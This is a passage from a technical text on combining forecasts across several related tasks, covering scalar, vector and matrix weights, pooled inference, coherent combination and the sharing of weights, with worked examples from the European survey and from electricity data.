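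combined forecast of task k = Σⱼ Σₗ wⱼ(k, l) fⱼ(l)

Each forecaster now has an m-by-m table of weights. The sum-to-one rule also changes, so that for the combined forecast of task k, the weights on the forecasts of task k must sum to one and the weights on the forecasts of any other task must sum to zero. With two forecasters, a combined growth forecast could be 0.6 times the first growth forecast, plus 0.4 times the second, plus 0.2 times the gap between their unemployment forecasts. The level of unemployment cancels out of that gap, so the unemployment forecasts affect the combined growth forecast only through their disagreement.

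Vector weighting is matrix weighting with every wⱼ(k, l) fixed at zero unless k and l are the same task. Scalar weighting is vector weighting with each forecaster's weights forced to be equal across tasks. (Penalties that only pull the tasks' weights towards each other fall between vector and scalar weighting.) If the covariances were known, matrix weights would therefore never have a higher error variance than vector weights on any task, nor vector weights a higher one than scalar weights. But the number of weights to estimate rises quickly from scalar to vector to matrix weighting.

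| Scheme | Free weights | With 34 forecasters and 6 tasks | Variances and covariances used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | p − 1 | 33 | 595 |
| Vector | m(p − 1) | 198 | 3,570 |
| Matrix | m²(p − 1) | 1,188 | 20,910 |

The numbers of forecasters and tasks come from *Flexible global forecast combinations* (Thompson, Qian and Vasnev, 2022), which used 85 to 90 quarters of data and kept the members of the European panel with at least 40 forecasts for every task. With normally distributed errors, 33 slopes and 85 quarters, estimating the weights for one task raises the error variance by about 65%, as calculated earlier.

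Matrix weighting needs 198 slopes for each task, because the combined error on task k is one forecaster's error on that task minus a weighted sum of that forecaster's disagreements with the other 33 on all six tasks. 85 quarters of data cannot determine 198 slopes. Even with a century of quarterly data, the same formula gives an inflation of 198/(400 − 199), so estimation would nearly double the error variance. Anyone who uses matrix weights on a panel this size has to restrict the covariances in some other way.

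Authors name these schemes differently, and "global" is especially confusing. Thompson and colleagues use "local" for vector weighting and "hard global" for scalar weighting. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2024), in *Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series*, use "global" for combinations in which every task's forecasts can affect every other task. A global combination therefore has the fewest weights in one paper and the most in the other. Troschke (1999), in *A Simulation Study To Compare Various Covariance Adjustment Techniques*, calls scalar, vector and matrix weighting "weak", "medium" and "strong" covariance adjustment.

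### What scalar weights depend on

Vector weights can minimise the error variance on each task separately. Scalar weights can't, because weights that suit one task may not suit another, so they need a criterion that adds up the tasks. The usual choice is total squared error. If Σ(k) is the error covariance matrix for task k, then for unbiased forecasters

total error variance = Σₖ **w**′Σ(k)**w** = **w**′(Σₖ Σ(k))**w**

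Thompson and colleagues point out that the best scalar weights depend only on the sum of the tasks' covariance matrices. Covariances between errors on different tasks have no effect. With signed weights, applying the Bates and Granger formula to that sum gives the best weights.

For two forecasters, the solution has a simple form. Let D(k) be the variance of the gap between the two forecasts of task k, and w*(k) the best weight on the first forecaster for that task alone. Then

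best scalar weight = Σₖ D(k) w*(k) / Σₖ D(k)

This is an average of the tasks' best weights that counts a task more when the forecasters disagree more on it. The loss from the restriction on each task is D(k) times the squared distance between w*(k) and this average.

### Specialists and generalists

Scalar weighting does worst when the forecasters are specialists. Suppose two forecasters have independent errors, with variances of 1 and 9 on the first task and 9 and 1 on the second. The best vector weights give each task's specialist 0.9 and the other forecaster 0.1, so the error variance on each task is 0.9² × 1 + 0.1² × 9 = 0.9. Both forecasters have a total variance of 10 across the two tasks, so the best scalar weights are equal. The error variance on each task is then (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, nearly three times as high as with vector weights.

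Restricting each forecaster to a scalar weight adds 1.6 to the error per task, while estimating vector weights adds only about 0.9/T, so a handful of past observations is enough to make separate weights worthwhile.

If the variances are instead 1 and 9 on the first task and 4 and 36 on the second, relative skill is the same on both. The best weights are then 0.9 and 0.1 on both tasks, so scalar weighting loses no accuracy and requires estimating one number instead of two.

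Most cases lie between these two. If the forecasters in the running example swap places on a second task, the best scalar weights are again equal. The choice on each task is then the same as before, between estimated and equal weights. These perform equally well at about 22 observations, or somewhat fewer if the scalar weights also have to be estimated.

Scalar weighting can lose accuracy even when the ratio of the forecasters' error variances is the same on every task, because the correlations matter too. Suppose two forecasters' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 on both tasks, but their correlation is 0.5 on the first task and 0.9 on the second. The best weight on the better forecaster is 0.68 on the first task and 1.29 on the second. The best scalar weight is 0.79, which is closer to 0.68 because the forecasters disagree more on the first task. Using it raises the variance of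 the combined forecast's error by about 0.016 on the first task and 0.069 on the second. Scalar weighting loses no accuracy when the tasks' covariance matrices are proportional to each other, and a shock that affects every forecaster equally on one task doesn't change that.

### Units, difficulty and rescaling

Adding squared errors across tasks makes the weights depend on the units. Suppose the specialists make the same forecasts, but their second task is measured in units a tenth as large. Its error variances become 900 and 100, and the sums over both tasks are 901 and 109. The best scalar weights change from one half each to about 0.11 for the first forecaster and 0.89 for the second. On the first task, where the first forecaster is the specialist, the error variance rises from 2.5 to 7.2.

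A more difficult task can dominate in the same way, even if all the tasks are in percentage points. This happens when the forecasters' individual errors on the task are large, which makes D(k) large. A shock that nobody could foresee also makes a task more difficult, but it doesn't change D(k) or the task's influence.

Rescaling each task before adding up the errors solves this problem. For example, dividing the errors by the standard deviation of the outcome removes the units. Thompson and colleagues do this for the European survey, and they also divide each task's squared-error term by the lowest value that separate weights can achieve on that task. Both the term and the lowest value include a shrinkage penalty. The weights then minimise the sum of each task's proportional distance from its own best result. For the specialists with the changed units, rescaling restores equal weights.

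Dividing by the lowest achievable variance also reduces the influence of unpredictable tasks. Suppose an unforeseeable shock with a variance of 9, in the original units, affects both specialists on the second task. The lowest achievable variances are then 0.9 on the first task and 9.9 on the second, so the second task has much less influence and the first forecaster's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.83. The error variance falls from 2.5 to 0.94 on the first task but rises from 11.5 to 15.3 on the second.

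Whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences of the errors. A central bank might reasonably care about proportional accuracy on each variable, but a grid operator that pays for every megawatt of error in any region should probably keep measuring errors in megawatts.

### Troschke's multivariate theory

Statisticians at Dortmund worked on combining forecasts of several variables at once in the late 1990s. Troschke (2002), in *Scalar mean square error optimal linear combination of multivariate forecasts*, objected that nearly all of the literature dealt with one variable at a time and so ignored information in how the variables interact. Troschke derives the weights that minimize the scalar mean square prediction error, which is the sum of the mean squared errors over the tasks. The derivation covers various linear combinations and assumes that the means and covariances of the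 outcomes and forecasts are known. It also yields a linear correction for a single forecaster's set of forecasts.

The earlier simulation report sets out the three classes of weights for two unbiased forecasters. Let Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ be the covariance matrices of each forecaster's errors across the tasks, and let Σ₁₂ contain the covariances between the first forecaster's errors and the second's, with Σ₂₁ as its transpose. The best matrix weight on the second forecaster is

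**L** = (Σ₁₁ − Σ₁₂)(Σ₁₁ + Σ₂₂ − Σ₁₂ − Σ₂₁)⁻¹

and the first forecaster gets **I** − **L**, where **I** is the identity matrix. This is the Bates and Granger formula with matrices in place of numbers. For vector weights, Troschke uses only the diagonals of these matrices, which gives the ordinary formula for each task. For scalar weights, the sums of the diagonals replace the matrices. The number of free weights is m², m and 1.

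The classes also use different definitions of the best weights. The best matrix weights minimise the whole error covariance matrix, which means they give the lowest error variance that matrix weights can achieve for every task and every weighted sum of tasks. *Pitman-closeness and the linear combination of multivariate forecasts* (Wenzel, 1998) derives the same weights by comparing how often each forecast is closer to the outcome. Scalar weights generally can't minimise the whole matrix, so Trenkler and Ihorst, who proposed them in 1995, minimised the total variance instead. The tasks' units matter only for scalar weights, because vector and matrix weights can minimise each task's error separately.

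In general, the best vector weights minimise only the variance of each task's own error, although Troschke also presents them as minimising the whole covariance matrix within their class. With the first covariance matrix in the simulation, the best vector weights on the second forecaster are 0.36 and 0.67, and the sum of the two combined errors has a variance of 3.33. Vector weights of −0.14 and 0.53 would reduce this variance to 0.03 but make the errors on the separate tasks larger. Someone who forecasts regions mainly to predict the national total would prefer the second set.

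### How much estimation costs each scheme

The simulation tested whether matrix weights are still best when the covariances are estimated. Each run drew 10, 25 or 50 observations of four correlated normal variables. Troschke then used the formulas above to combine two pairs of sample averages, rather than forecasts, as two estimates of the same pair of numbers. The simulation used ten covariance matrices and 1,000 runs for each setting. The table shows the squared error for three of the covariance matrices, relative to that of the best matrix weights with known covariances.

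| Best weights in truth | Observations | Scalar | Vector | Matrix | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | 10 | 3.59 | 3.35 | 1.40 | 3.29 |
| Matrix | 50 | 3.28 | 2.91 | 1.02 | 3.36 |
| Vector | 10 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| Vector | 50 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Scalar | 10 | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.36 | 1.20 |
| Scalar | 50 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.19 |

When other tasks' forecasts were useful, leaving them out roughly tripled the error, and matrix weights were much better even with ten observations. When those forecasts weren't useful, matrix weights did about a third worse with ten observations and only slightly worse with fifty. When vector weights were truly best, scalar weights still did slightly better than vector weights with ten observations, because the restriction added less error than it removed from estimation.

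Estimating matrix weights raised the error by about 30–40% with 10 observations, 10% with 25 and 4% with 50. These losses are almost exactly what normal theory predicts. Under that theory, the proportional loss from estimating q slopes per task, along with the averages, is q/(n − q − 2) for n observations. With two forecasters and two tasks, q is 2 for matrix weights, which gives 33%, 10% and 4%. The losses were similar across all ten covariance matrices because they depend on the number of weights and hardly at all on the covariances.

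Troschke concluded that one should include additional variables whenever possible and combine them all, which goes too far for a large panel. The simulation had two slopes per task, whereas the European survey would have 198, and the loss rises steeply as the number of slopes approaches the number of observations. The simulation also kept the covariance matrices fixed, although Troschke acknowledged that they are unlikely to stay fixed with real forecasts. Most of the matrices were chosen from a randomly generated set to cover a wide range of scalar weights, so the very large gains are weak evidence of how useful other tasks' forecasts are in practice.

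Troschke also proposed estimating the matrix weights first, then switching to vector weights if the estimate looks nearly diagonal or to scalar weights if it looks nearly a multiple of the identity. This is hard to do on a short record. When the true weights were exactly diagonal, the squared error of the weights estimated from ten observations averaged 1.7 times the squared size of the true weights, so an estimate would seldom look diagonal.

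### Pooled inference from many experts

Forecasts from other tasks can help because a forecaster may make related errors on all of them. *Combining Forecasts from Multiple Experts for Multiple Variables*, published in *Management Science*, uses this idea in a method called pooled inference. The method models each forecast error as the result of a factor common to all the forecasts, one specific to the variable, one specific to the expert, and noise. When the covariances are known, pooling is equivalent to combining less noisy forecasts of one variable at a time.

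Suppose two forecasters predict two tasks, and every error contains independent noise with a variance of 1. In any given quarter, the second forecaster is also too optimistic or too pessimistic about everything, which adds the same amount to its errors on both tasks. This shared error has a variance of 4. On the first task alone, the forecasters' error variances are therefore 1 and 5, the best weights are 0.83 and 0.17, and the combined forecast has an error variance of 0.83.

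Suppose that higher numbers are more optimistic on both tasks. If the second forecaster's number for the other task is unusually high compared with the first forecaster's, the second forecaster is probably too optimistic that quarter. Matrix weights correct for this. The best ones put 0.7 and 0.3 on the two forecasts of the first task and subtract 0.2 times the amount by which the second forecaster's number exceeds the first's on the other task. The combined variance falls to 0.70. The less accurate forecaster's own-task weight almost doubles because the matrix weights can remove much of its error.

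Splitting each forecaster's two forecasts into their average and their departures from it shows the equivalence. Optimism affects only the average. Averaging halves the noise variance, so the averages have error variances of 0.5 and 4.5, and their best weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The departures contain only noise, so their best weights are equal. Adding the two parts back together gives the matrix weights above. With six tasks instead of two, the noise variance of the average falls to a sixth of a single forecast's, and the combined variance falls to 0.58. The combined variance can't fall below 0.5, which is what it would be if both forecasters had only noise.

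The gain depends on differences between the forecasters. If both had the same tendency to optimism, equal weights would be best for the averages as well as the departures, and the combination would reduce to the simple average of the forecasts of the first task. The common factor and the variable-specific factor do not contribute to the gain, because they shift all forecasters' errors on a task together and so cancel out of the differences between their forecasts. Pooling is therefore unlikely to help much with a panel like the US one, where Elliott and Liao found that most forecasters were about equally accurate, unless the forecasters' errors have different sources.

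A factor model also requires far fewer estimates. For the European survey, it would need at most 245 variances, one for each factor and one for each forecast's noise, instead of 20,910 separate variances and covariances. The *Management Science* paper derives a form of the combined forecast for unknown covariances and reports that the calculations remain manageable with many variables. Its empirical claim is only that "in some forecasting environments" pooled inference can outperform widely used methods that treat each variable separately.

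### Coherent combination for series that must add up

Some tasks are linked by an accounting identity. For example, GDP equals the sum of its expenditure components, and a country's electricity use equals the sum of its regions' use. When the forecasts for each variable are combined separately, the results usually violate such identities. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo derive the most accurate linear combination that satisfies them, assuming unbiased forecasts and a known covariance matrix for all the errors.

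The solution has two steps. The first combines all the forecasts for all the tasks with the best matrix weights. The second adjusts the combined forecasts so that they add up, changing each one in proportion to the covariance between its error and the discrepancy.

For example, suppose the first step gives a total of 100 and two parts of 57 and 39, which add up to 96. The errors are uncorrelated, with variances of 2 for the total and 1 for each part, so the discrepancy has a variance of 4. The total falls by half the discrepancy, to 98, and the parts rise by 1 each, to 58 and 40. The error variance falls from 2 to 1 for the total and from 1 to 0.75 for each part.

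Unlike the other constraints discussed so far, this one doesn't rule out the most accurate combination, because the outcomes always satisfy the identity. If errors are uncorrelated across tasks, the first step reduces to ordinary vector weighting, but the adjustment then produces matrix weights by making every combined forecast depend on the forecasts for all the other tasks. When the covariances are estimated, the adjustment can still reduce accuracy by changing the wrong forecasts too much.

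Girolimetto and Di Fonzo tested the method on daily Australian electricity generation, with 15 energy sources and 8 totals and subtotals. Three statistical models supplied forecasts for one to seven days ahead, and the first training period was 140 days. With 23 series and three models, full weight matrices would contain 1,058 free weights. To make estimation feasible, they set the covariances between different models' errors to zero and shrank the remaining covariances.

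In *Energy load forecasting using Terna public data*, Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2025) applied matrix weighting to the Italian grid operator Terna's forecasts of electricity demand in seven zones for every quarter-hour of 2024. The only other forecaster was a naive rule that repeats the previous day's demand at the same time. They re-estimated the weights each day from the previous four weeks, again with a shrunken covariance matrix, and added up the zonal forecasts to get the national forecast.

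The table shows mean absolute errors averaged over all series and horizons. The Australian figures are relative to equal weights, and the Italian ones are relative to Terna's own forecasts.

| Method | Australia | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Vector weights, inversely proportional to squared errors | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| The same, then adjusted to add up | 0.988 | 0.977 |
| Matrix weights that add up | 0.984 | 0.936 |

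In Australia, most of the small improvement came from making the forecasts add up, and adding matrix weights gained only another 0.4 percentage points. Convex weights estimated separately for each series were 3% worse than equal weights. The matrix-weight method had a larger advantage in simulations, where it ranked first in 101 of 108 settings, with errors up to 17% below those of equal weights. But the simulations gave each forecaster independent noise, which suits a method that sets the covariances between forecasters to zero.

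The Italian result is more surprising. The naive rule's error for national demand was 4.7 times Terna's, and the equal average of the two forecasts had 2.5 times Terna's error. Vector weights barely improved on Terna's national forecast, but matrix weights reduced its error by 7%. That improvement was statistically significant in 72% of the 96 quarter-hours. With two forecasters, each zone needs only seven free weights, far fewer than in the European survey.

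The gap between Terna's forecast and the naive one is the change in demand that Terna expects from one day to the next. This gap did little to help correct Terna's forecast within a single zone. The larger gain from matrix weights suggests that Terna's errors in one zone were partly predictable from the changes it expected in the others. The naive forecast may also contain newer data, since Terna publishes its forecasts a day ahead and the combination is computed only after the previous day's demand has been measured. But the combination with vector weights used the same data, so timing alone doesn't explain why matrix weights did so much better.

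## Sharing weights across related forecasting tasks

Matrix weights use the forecasts made for other tasks, while scalar weights use only the forecasts of the task itself. Under an equality constraint, past errors on all the tasks determine each forecaster's scalar weight. A forecaster's inflation record can therefore help improve the growth forecast, even though the growth combination includes no inflation forecasts.

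### How errors on one task set the weights on another

Suppose two forecasters each predict the same two tasks, and their errors on one task are independent of their errors on the other. On both tasks, the gap between the two forecasts has variance D and the smallest attainable error variance is s². The best weight on the first forecaster differs by δ between the tasks.

With separate weights, the estimation cost is s²/T per task, as derived earlier. A shared weight has 2T observations behind it, so its estimation cost is half as large. But its target is the average of the two best weights, which is δ/2 away from each of them, and this adds a restriction cost of D(δ/2)²:

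cost per task with separate weights = s²/T

cost per task with a shared weight = s²/(2T) + Dδ²/4

The shared weight is more accurate on average when

δ²D < 2s²/T

Two forecasters whose errors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1 give D = 2 and s² = 0.5, and other pairs can have the same values but unequal best weights. For these values, sharing weights gives more accurate forecasts below about 12 observations if the best weights on the two tasks differ by 0.2, and below 200 observations, or fifty years of quarterly data, if they differ by 0.05.

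Each separately estimated weight has a variance of s²/(TD), so the difference between the two estimates has a variance of 2s²/(TD). The condition therefore means that sharing is better when the true difference between the best weights is smaller than the standard error of the estimated difference. With the 85 quarters of data in this example, that standard error is about 0.08.

The records need not be equally long. If the tasks have T₁ and T₂ observations and every observation counts equally towards the shared weight, the condition becomes

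δ²D < s²(1/T₁ + 1/T₂)

The condition is the same for both tasks, so under these assumptions sharing either helps both or harms both. If T₁ is 20, T₂ is 100 and δ is 0.1, sharing lowers the first task's total loss from 0.025 to 0.018, and the second task's from 0.0050 to 0.0047. The task with the shorter record gains much more because the other task supplies most of the data.

Sharing can also go from helping accuracy to hurting it as the second task gets more data. With 20 observations on the first task and δ at 0.1, sharing helps however many observations the second task has. With δ at 0.2, it helps only if the second task has nine or fewer, because more would pull the shared weight too close to that task's best weight. With δ at 0.5, sharing almost never helps.

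The same three cases appear in a machine-learning study of two regression tasks, *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers* (2020). The tasks share the first layer of a two-layer linear network. In the simulation, the squared distance between the two tasks' coefficients is about 2μ². At μ = 0.2, combining the data improves predictions for the target task whatever the other task's sample size. At 0.3 or 0.35, it helps only for a limited range of sample sizes, and at 0.45 it always makes predictions worse. The study concerns regression coefficients in general, which include combination weights.

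Adding further tasks helps less and less. With m tasks, the shared weight's estimation cost is s²/(mT). Let v be the average squared distance between the tasks' best weights and their mean. Sharing then wins when

Dv < (1 − 1/m) s²/T

In the example with δ = 0.2, v is 0.01. If v stays the same, the break-even record lengthens from about 12 observations with two tasks to 21 with six, and it cannot exceed 25. Sharing weights across two tasks removes half of the estimation error, so additional tasks can only reduce the remaining half.

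A shared weight is useful only if it also outperforms equal weights. Suppose the best weights are 0.75 on one task and 0.55 on the other, with an average of 0.65. Equal weights then increase the loss by 0.065 per task relative to the best weights. Equal weights are the best choice below about 6 observations, a shared weight is best between 6 and 12, and separate weights are best above 12. If the best weights were 0.75 and 0.70, a shared weight would be best from about 3 observations to 200. A shared weight is most useful when one forecaster is better than the other by a similar margin on every task.

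### Tasks that share shocks

So far the two tasks have had independent errors, which is rare in economics. A recession affects both growth and unemployment, and one-year-ahead forecasts miss many of the same events as two-year-ahead forecasts. When errors are correlated in this way, a second task adds less information than its number of observations suggests.

The error in an estimated weight comes from chance correlation, in the sample, between the gap between the forecasts and the combined error. If the same chance correlation appears on both tasks, averaging the two estimates does not remove it. Let r be the correlation between the two tasks' estimated weights from sample to sample. The estimation cost of the shared weight rises from s²/(2T) to (1 + r)s²/(2T), and the condition for sharing becomes

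δ²D < 2s²(1 − r)/T

With normally distributed errors, r is the correlation between the two tasks' combined errors multiplied by the correlation between their forecast gaps, provided that neither task's gap is correlated with the other task's combined error. A shared shock therefore reduces the transfer of information only if the forecasters also disagree in the same way on both tasks, as they would if the one who is more optimistic about next year is also more optimistic about the year after. Two negative correlations have the same effect as two positive ones. For example, an optimist forecasts high growth and low unemployment, and a recession lowers growth and raises unemployment, so both correlations are negative and their product is positive.

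A shock also makes each task harder to forecast, which is a reason to share weights. The table uses the example with δ = 0.2, with a shock of variance 2 added to every forecaster's error.

| Added shock | Correlation between the tasks' gaps | Sharing wins below |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | about 12 observations |
| A different shock on each task | Any | about 62 |
| The same shock on both tasks | 0.75 | about 25 |
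| The same shock on both tasks | 1 | about 12 |

Sharing weights helps less under a common shock than under separate shocks of the same size, but it always helps at least as much as it would with no shock.

*Inference for Forecasting Accuracy* (Kutta, Schumann and Dette, 2025) derives the general version for panel data, in which many units, such as people or regions, each have their own regression. Each task corresponds to a unit, the forecast gaps correspond to the predictors, and the weights correspond to the slopes. The expected squared error of separate regressions minus that of a single pooled regression equals the variance of the separate predictions, minus the squared bias that pooling causes when the slopes differ, minus the variance of the pooled predictions. The variance of the pooled predictions is a sum over pairs of units, and each pair's term combines the covariance of their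 errors with the products of their predictors. Here too, shared errors affect the variance only if the predictors move together.

In their theory, the variance of the separate predictions shrinks like 1/T, and the pooled variance like 1/(NT) for N units. The pooled rate holds only if the dependence between units fades with distance, which is plausible for people or regions but not for six forecasts of one economy. If r is 0.6 for every pair of six tasks, the six contain about as much information on the weights as 1.5 independent tasks. By the earlier formula, with 34 forecasters and 85 quarters, estimating separate signed weights adds 65% to the minimum variance. Sharing weights across six independent tasks would reduce this increase to 7%, but with r at 0.6 it would fall only to roughly 35%.

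Kutta and colleagues also object to deciding whether to pool by testing whether the slopes are equal. With many units, such tests detect differences too small to matter for forecasting and so discourage pooling that would help. With two tasks and a short record, such a test leads to sharing too often, just as the F-test leads to keeping the sum-to-one rule too often. Kutta and colleagues instead construct a confidence interval for the difference in forecast error.

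### Related variables and related skill

Two variables can be closely related without having similar best weights. The best weights depend on how the forecasters compare with each other, and a correlation between the outcomes is little guide to that. Growth and unemployment move together over the business cycle, for example, but one forecaster may have a good model of the labour market and a poor one of investment. Unrelated variables can also have similar best weights, as when the same weather model is better for forecasting electricity demand in two distant countries.

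The relation between the variables can even be a reason not to share weights, because it tends to raise r. Sharing works best between tasks on which the same forecasters do well but different shocks cause the errors. Forecasts of the same variable at different horizons usually meet the first condition better than the second.

Rich and Tracy (2024), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, measured how far accuracy carries over between tasks in the European Central Bank's survey. They used the rounds from 1999 to the third quarter of 2018 and kept forecasters with at least 50 answers for a task, which left between 21 and 34 people per task. For each quarter, they subtracted the panel's average absolute error from each forecaster's, then averaged the differences over time. A forecaster with a negative average was more accurate than the panel.

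They then correlated these averages across tasks. For point forecasts, most correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4. The correlation between inflation one year ahead and two years ahead was 0.43. Correlations were generally higher for one variable at two horizons than for two variables at one horizon. Growth and unemployment had a clear positive correlation one year ahead and a much weaker one two years ahead. The correlation between growth and inflation one year ahead was slightly negative, so forecasters who did better on one tended to do slightly worse on the other.

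These correlations are an imperfect measure of whether the weights should be the same. Each average reflects luck as well as skill. Luck that differs between tasks makes the correlation lower than that of true skill, while luck that two tasks share makes it higher. For example, a pessimist looks skilful at both horizons if a recession arrives. The best weights also depend on the correlations between forecasters' errors, which Rich and Tracy's measure leaves out. Still, given these figures, it would be surprising if all six tasks had the same best weights. Sharing weights seems safest between the two horizons of a single variable.

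Forecasts of whole distributions gave much higher correlations, usually between 0.7 and 0.8. Rich and Tracy suggest this may be because forecasters round their point forecasts more and use more judgement in them. It may also be because some forecasters habitually report distributions that are too narrow or too wide, which is likely to affect every variable. Either way, the case for scalar weights looks stronger for distributions than for point forecasts.

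Rich and Tracy also found that most participants' accuracy relative to the panel depended on how hard the period was to forecast. Some did better in calm periods and others in volatile ones, and comparatively few were better or worse than average in both. For one-year growth forecasts, they compared a forecaster who did better in calm periods with one who did better in volatile periods. The two had equal expected errors when the panel's average absolute error was 0.83 percentage points, a level it exceeded about 40% of the time.

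Forecasters show some sign of keeping their type across variables. When Rich and Tracy allowed for estimation error in the point forecasts, about a third of the 23 participants who forecast often enough in all six tasks fell mostly into one type. For distribution forecasts, 19 of the 23 did. If forecasters do keep their type, the best weights for the different tasks may change together, which would make it easier to share weights across tasks than to rely on weights from a different period.

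### Hard sharing, soft sharing and task groups

Thompson and colleagues propose a framework that ranges from separate weights to scalar weights (hard sharing). Soft sharing lets the weights differ but penalizes the differences. The user can also divide the tasks into groups and share weights only within each group.

To see what the penalty does, take two forecasters again and let ŵ(k) be the weight estimated from task k alone. With a penalty on squared differences, soft sharing chooses the weights w(k) to minimise

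Σₖ D(k)(w(k) − ŵ(k))² + λ Σₖ (w(k) − w̄)²

where w̄ is the average of the w(k). The first sum is the loss of fit to past data from moving away from the separate estimates, and the second is the penalty. Setting the slope to zero gives

w(k) = (D(k)ŵ(k) + λw̄) / (D(k) + λ)

Each task's weight is a compromise between its own estimate and the average. At λ = 0 the weights are separate, and as λ grows they approach hard sharing. The penalty moves a task's weight less when D(k) is large, which is sensible because the data determine the weight more precisely when the forecasters disagree a lot.

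When the tasks have the same D, soft sharing leaves w̄ where it was and keeps a fraction D/(D + λ) of each task's distance from it. For two tasks with independent errors, the best fraction to keep is

δ² / (δ² + 2s²/(TD))

This is the squared true difference between the best weights, divided by the expected square of the estimated difference. The table gives the loss in accuracy per task for the earlier example, with best weights of 0.75 and 0.55. The loss from equal weights is 0.065 in every row.

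| Periods | Separate weights | Hard sharing | Best soft sharing | Fraction of the difference kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 29% |
| 12 | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.031 | 49% |
| 40 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.011 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 89% |

Soft sharing helps most when separate weights and hard sharing are about equally accurate, as they are with 12 periods. The best compromise between them then has a loss a quarter lower than either. With long records, soft sharing is hardly better than separate weights, but unlike hard sharing, it doesn't reduce accuracy.

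The last two columns assume that the user knows δ. With two forecasters and two tasks, the data provide only one estimated difference between weights, and its square is a very noisy estimate of δ². There are 165 free differences with 34 forecasters and six tasks, so the data can provide a much better estimate of their typical size. A single penalty strength is then far easier to estimate than the weights.

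Sharing weights within groups helps when one task doesn't belong with the others. Suppose that six tasks have D = 2, s² = 0.5 and 12 periods of data, and that the best weight is 0.6 for five of them and 0.9 for the sixth. Hard sharing across all six lowers the average added error from 0.042 to 0.032. The added error falls to 0.012 for each of the five similar tasks but more than triples to 0.132 for the sixth, which a user who looks only at the average would miss. Giving the sixth task its own weight and sharing among the other five would lower the average to 0.014.

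In a survey with three variables and two horizons, the natural choices are to group the six tasks by variable, by horizon or not at all. Grouping by variable puts two tasks in each group, so it can at best halve the error added by estimating the weights. Putting all six tasks in one group could cut that error to a sixth, but only if they have nearly the same best weights and independent forecast errors. Rich and Tracy's correlations favour grouping by variable as far as similarity of the best weights is concerned. But the two horizons of a variable probably also share the most shocks, which would make their forecast errors less independent.

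Compromises of this kind can work well in larger panels. *Forecasting with panel data* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2024) compares models fitted separately to each series, models pooled across series, and methods in between. One intermediate method combines forecasts from different kinds of model. Its main version uses the same combination weights for every series, which is a form of hard sharing. Another, empirical Bayes, averages separate and pooled estimates of a model's coefficients, giving the pooled estimates more weight when the series appear more similar. This is similar to soft sharing, but applied to coefficients instead of combination weights.

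For house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas, pooling lowered the average squared error by 8% compared with separate models, but the separate models were more accurate when the predictors were close to their sample averages. The separate models were the least accurate method in more than half of the areas. Empirical Bayes and the combinations did better than the separate models in over 90% of areas.

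The second application used 187 components of US consumer prices. Separate models were the worst method for 44% of the components and pooled models for 40%, though pooled models were also the best for 20%. Combinations beat the separate models for 73% to 97% of the components, depending on the version. Empirical Bayes beat them for 98% and was never the worst method. Pesaran and colleagues note that pooling carries a high risk of poor forecasts for series whose parameters are far from the average. The sixth task above has this problem.

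These comparisons support partial sharing in general but do not directly test shared combination weights. The benchmark is a single separate model, so some of the combinations' advantage comes from combining itself. Hundreds of series also make it possible to estimate a few shared weights very precisely, but a survey with six tasks and dozens of forecasters would gain much less precision from sharing.

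### As many forecasters as periods

The gain from sharing depends heavily on the number of forecasters. Suppose that there are 50 forecasters and 50 periods.

Without some other penalty, 50 periods are too few to estimate 49 free weights separately for each task, and the formula for the variance added by estimation gives no finite value. If the tasks had identical best weights and independent errors, hard sharing across two of them would provide 100 observations, but estimation error would still raise the variance to nearly double its minimum. Sharing across ten tasks would provide 500 observations and reduce the increase to about 11%.

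If the tasks are closely related, almost any sharing is better than none, and each additional task helps. If they are unrelated, the shared weights estimate an average that does not suit any particular task. Hard sharing may still do better than unpenalised separate weights, because those are so unreliable. The average of many unrelated sets of weights also tends to be less extreme than any one of them, so hard sharing acts partly as shrinkage towards moderate weights.

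By contrast, in a panel with five forecasters and 50 periods, estimating separate weights would raise the variance only 9% above its minimum, and sharing could remove at most that increase. Sharing can therefore help most in large surveys with short histories, and much less when someone combines a handful of models.

### The test on the European survey

The European survey is a large panel of this kind. Thompson and colleagues developed shared-weight versions of several existing combination methods and tested them on the survey and on simulated data. In the survey, they found that combinations with shared weights can be more accurate than those with separate weights for each task.

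An improvement from sharing weights could come from shared skill across tasks, but it could also come mainly from less noisy weights. Sharing reduces this noise even if the tasks have nothing in common, and another form of shrinkage might reduce it about as well. We could conclude that information about skill passes between tasks only if shared weights were more accurate than separate weights that already had the right amount of shrinkage.

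An advantage found in calm years may not last, since Rich and Tracy's findings suggest that forecasters who earn high weights in such years are not necessarily the best ones in a crisis. A crisis can also hide an advantage that does last. Suppose a combination has a squared error of 0.85 and equal weights have an error of 1. If an unforeseeable shock adds 9 to both, the errors become 9.85 and 10. The combination's relative advantage shrinks from 15% to 1.5%, although the absolute difference is still 0.15.

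The survey also contains fewer separate trials than rounds, because one-year forecasts made a quarter apart have nine months in common. Meyler (2020) dealt with this overlap by comparing only rounds a year apart. Rich and Tracy (2021) point out in an earlier version of *All Forecasters Are Not the Same* that this leaves at most 20 observations from the survey's first twenty years.

Common shocks make the six tasks weaker evidence than six independent tasks would be, just as they reduce the information that tasks can transfer to one another. If unemployment falls unexpectedly for several years, a combination that happens to favour optimists about the labour market can be more accurate in nearly every quarter, at both horizons.

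## Evidence from horizons, quantiles and places

The European survey adds only four rounds a year, but other fields produce outcomes much faster. During the pandemic, US states and territories reported COVID-19 cases and deaths every week, and the German electricity market sets a price for each hour of the next day. With that much data, separate weights for each task should be easier to estimate, if the forecasters' relative skill lasts long enough for the weights to be useful.

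### Separate weights by horizon for COVID-19

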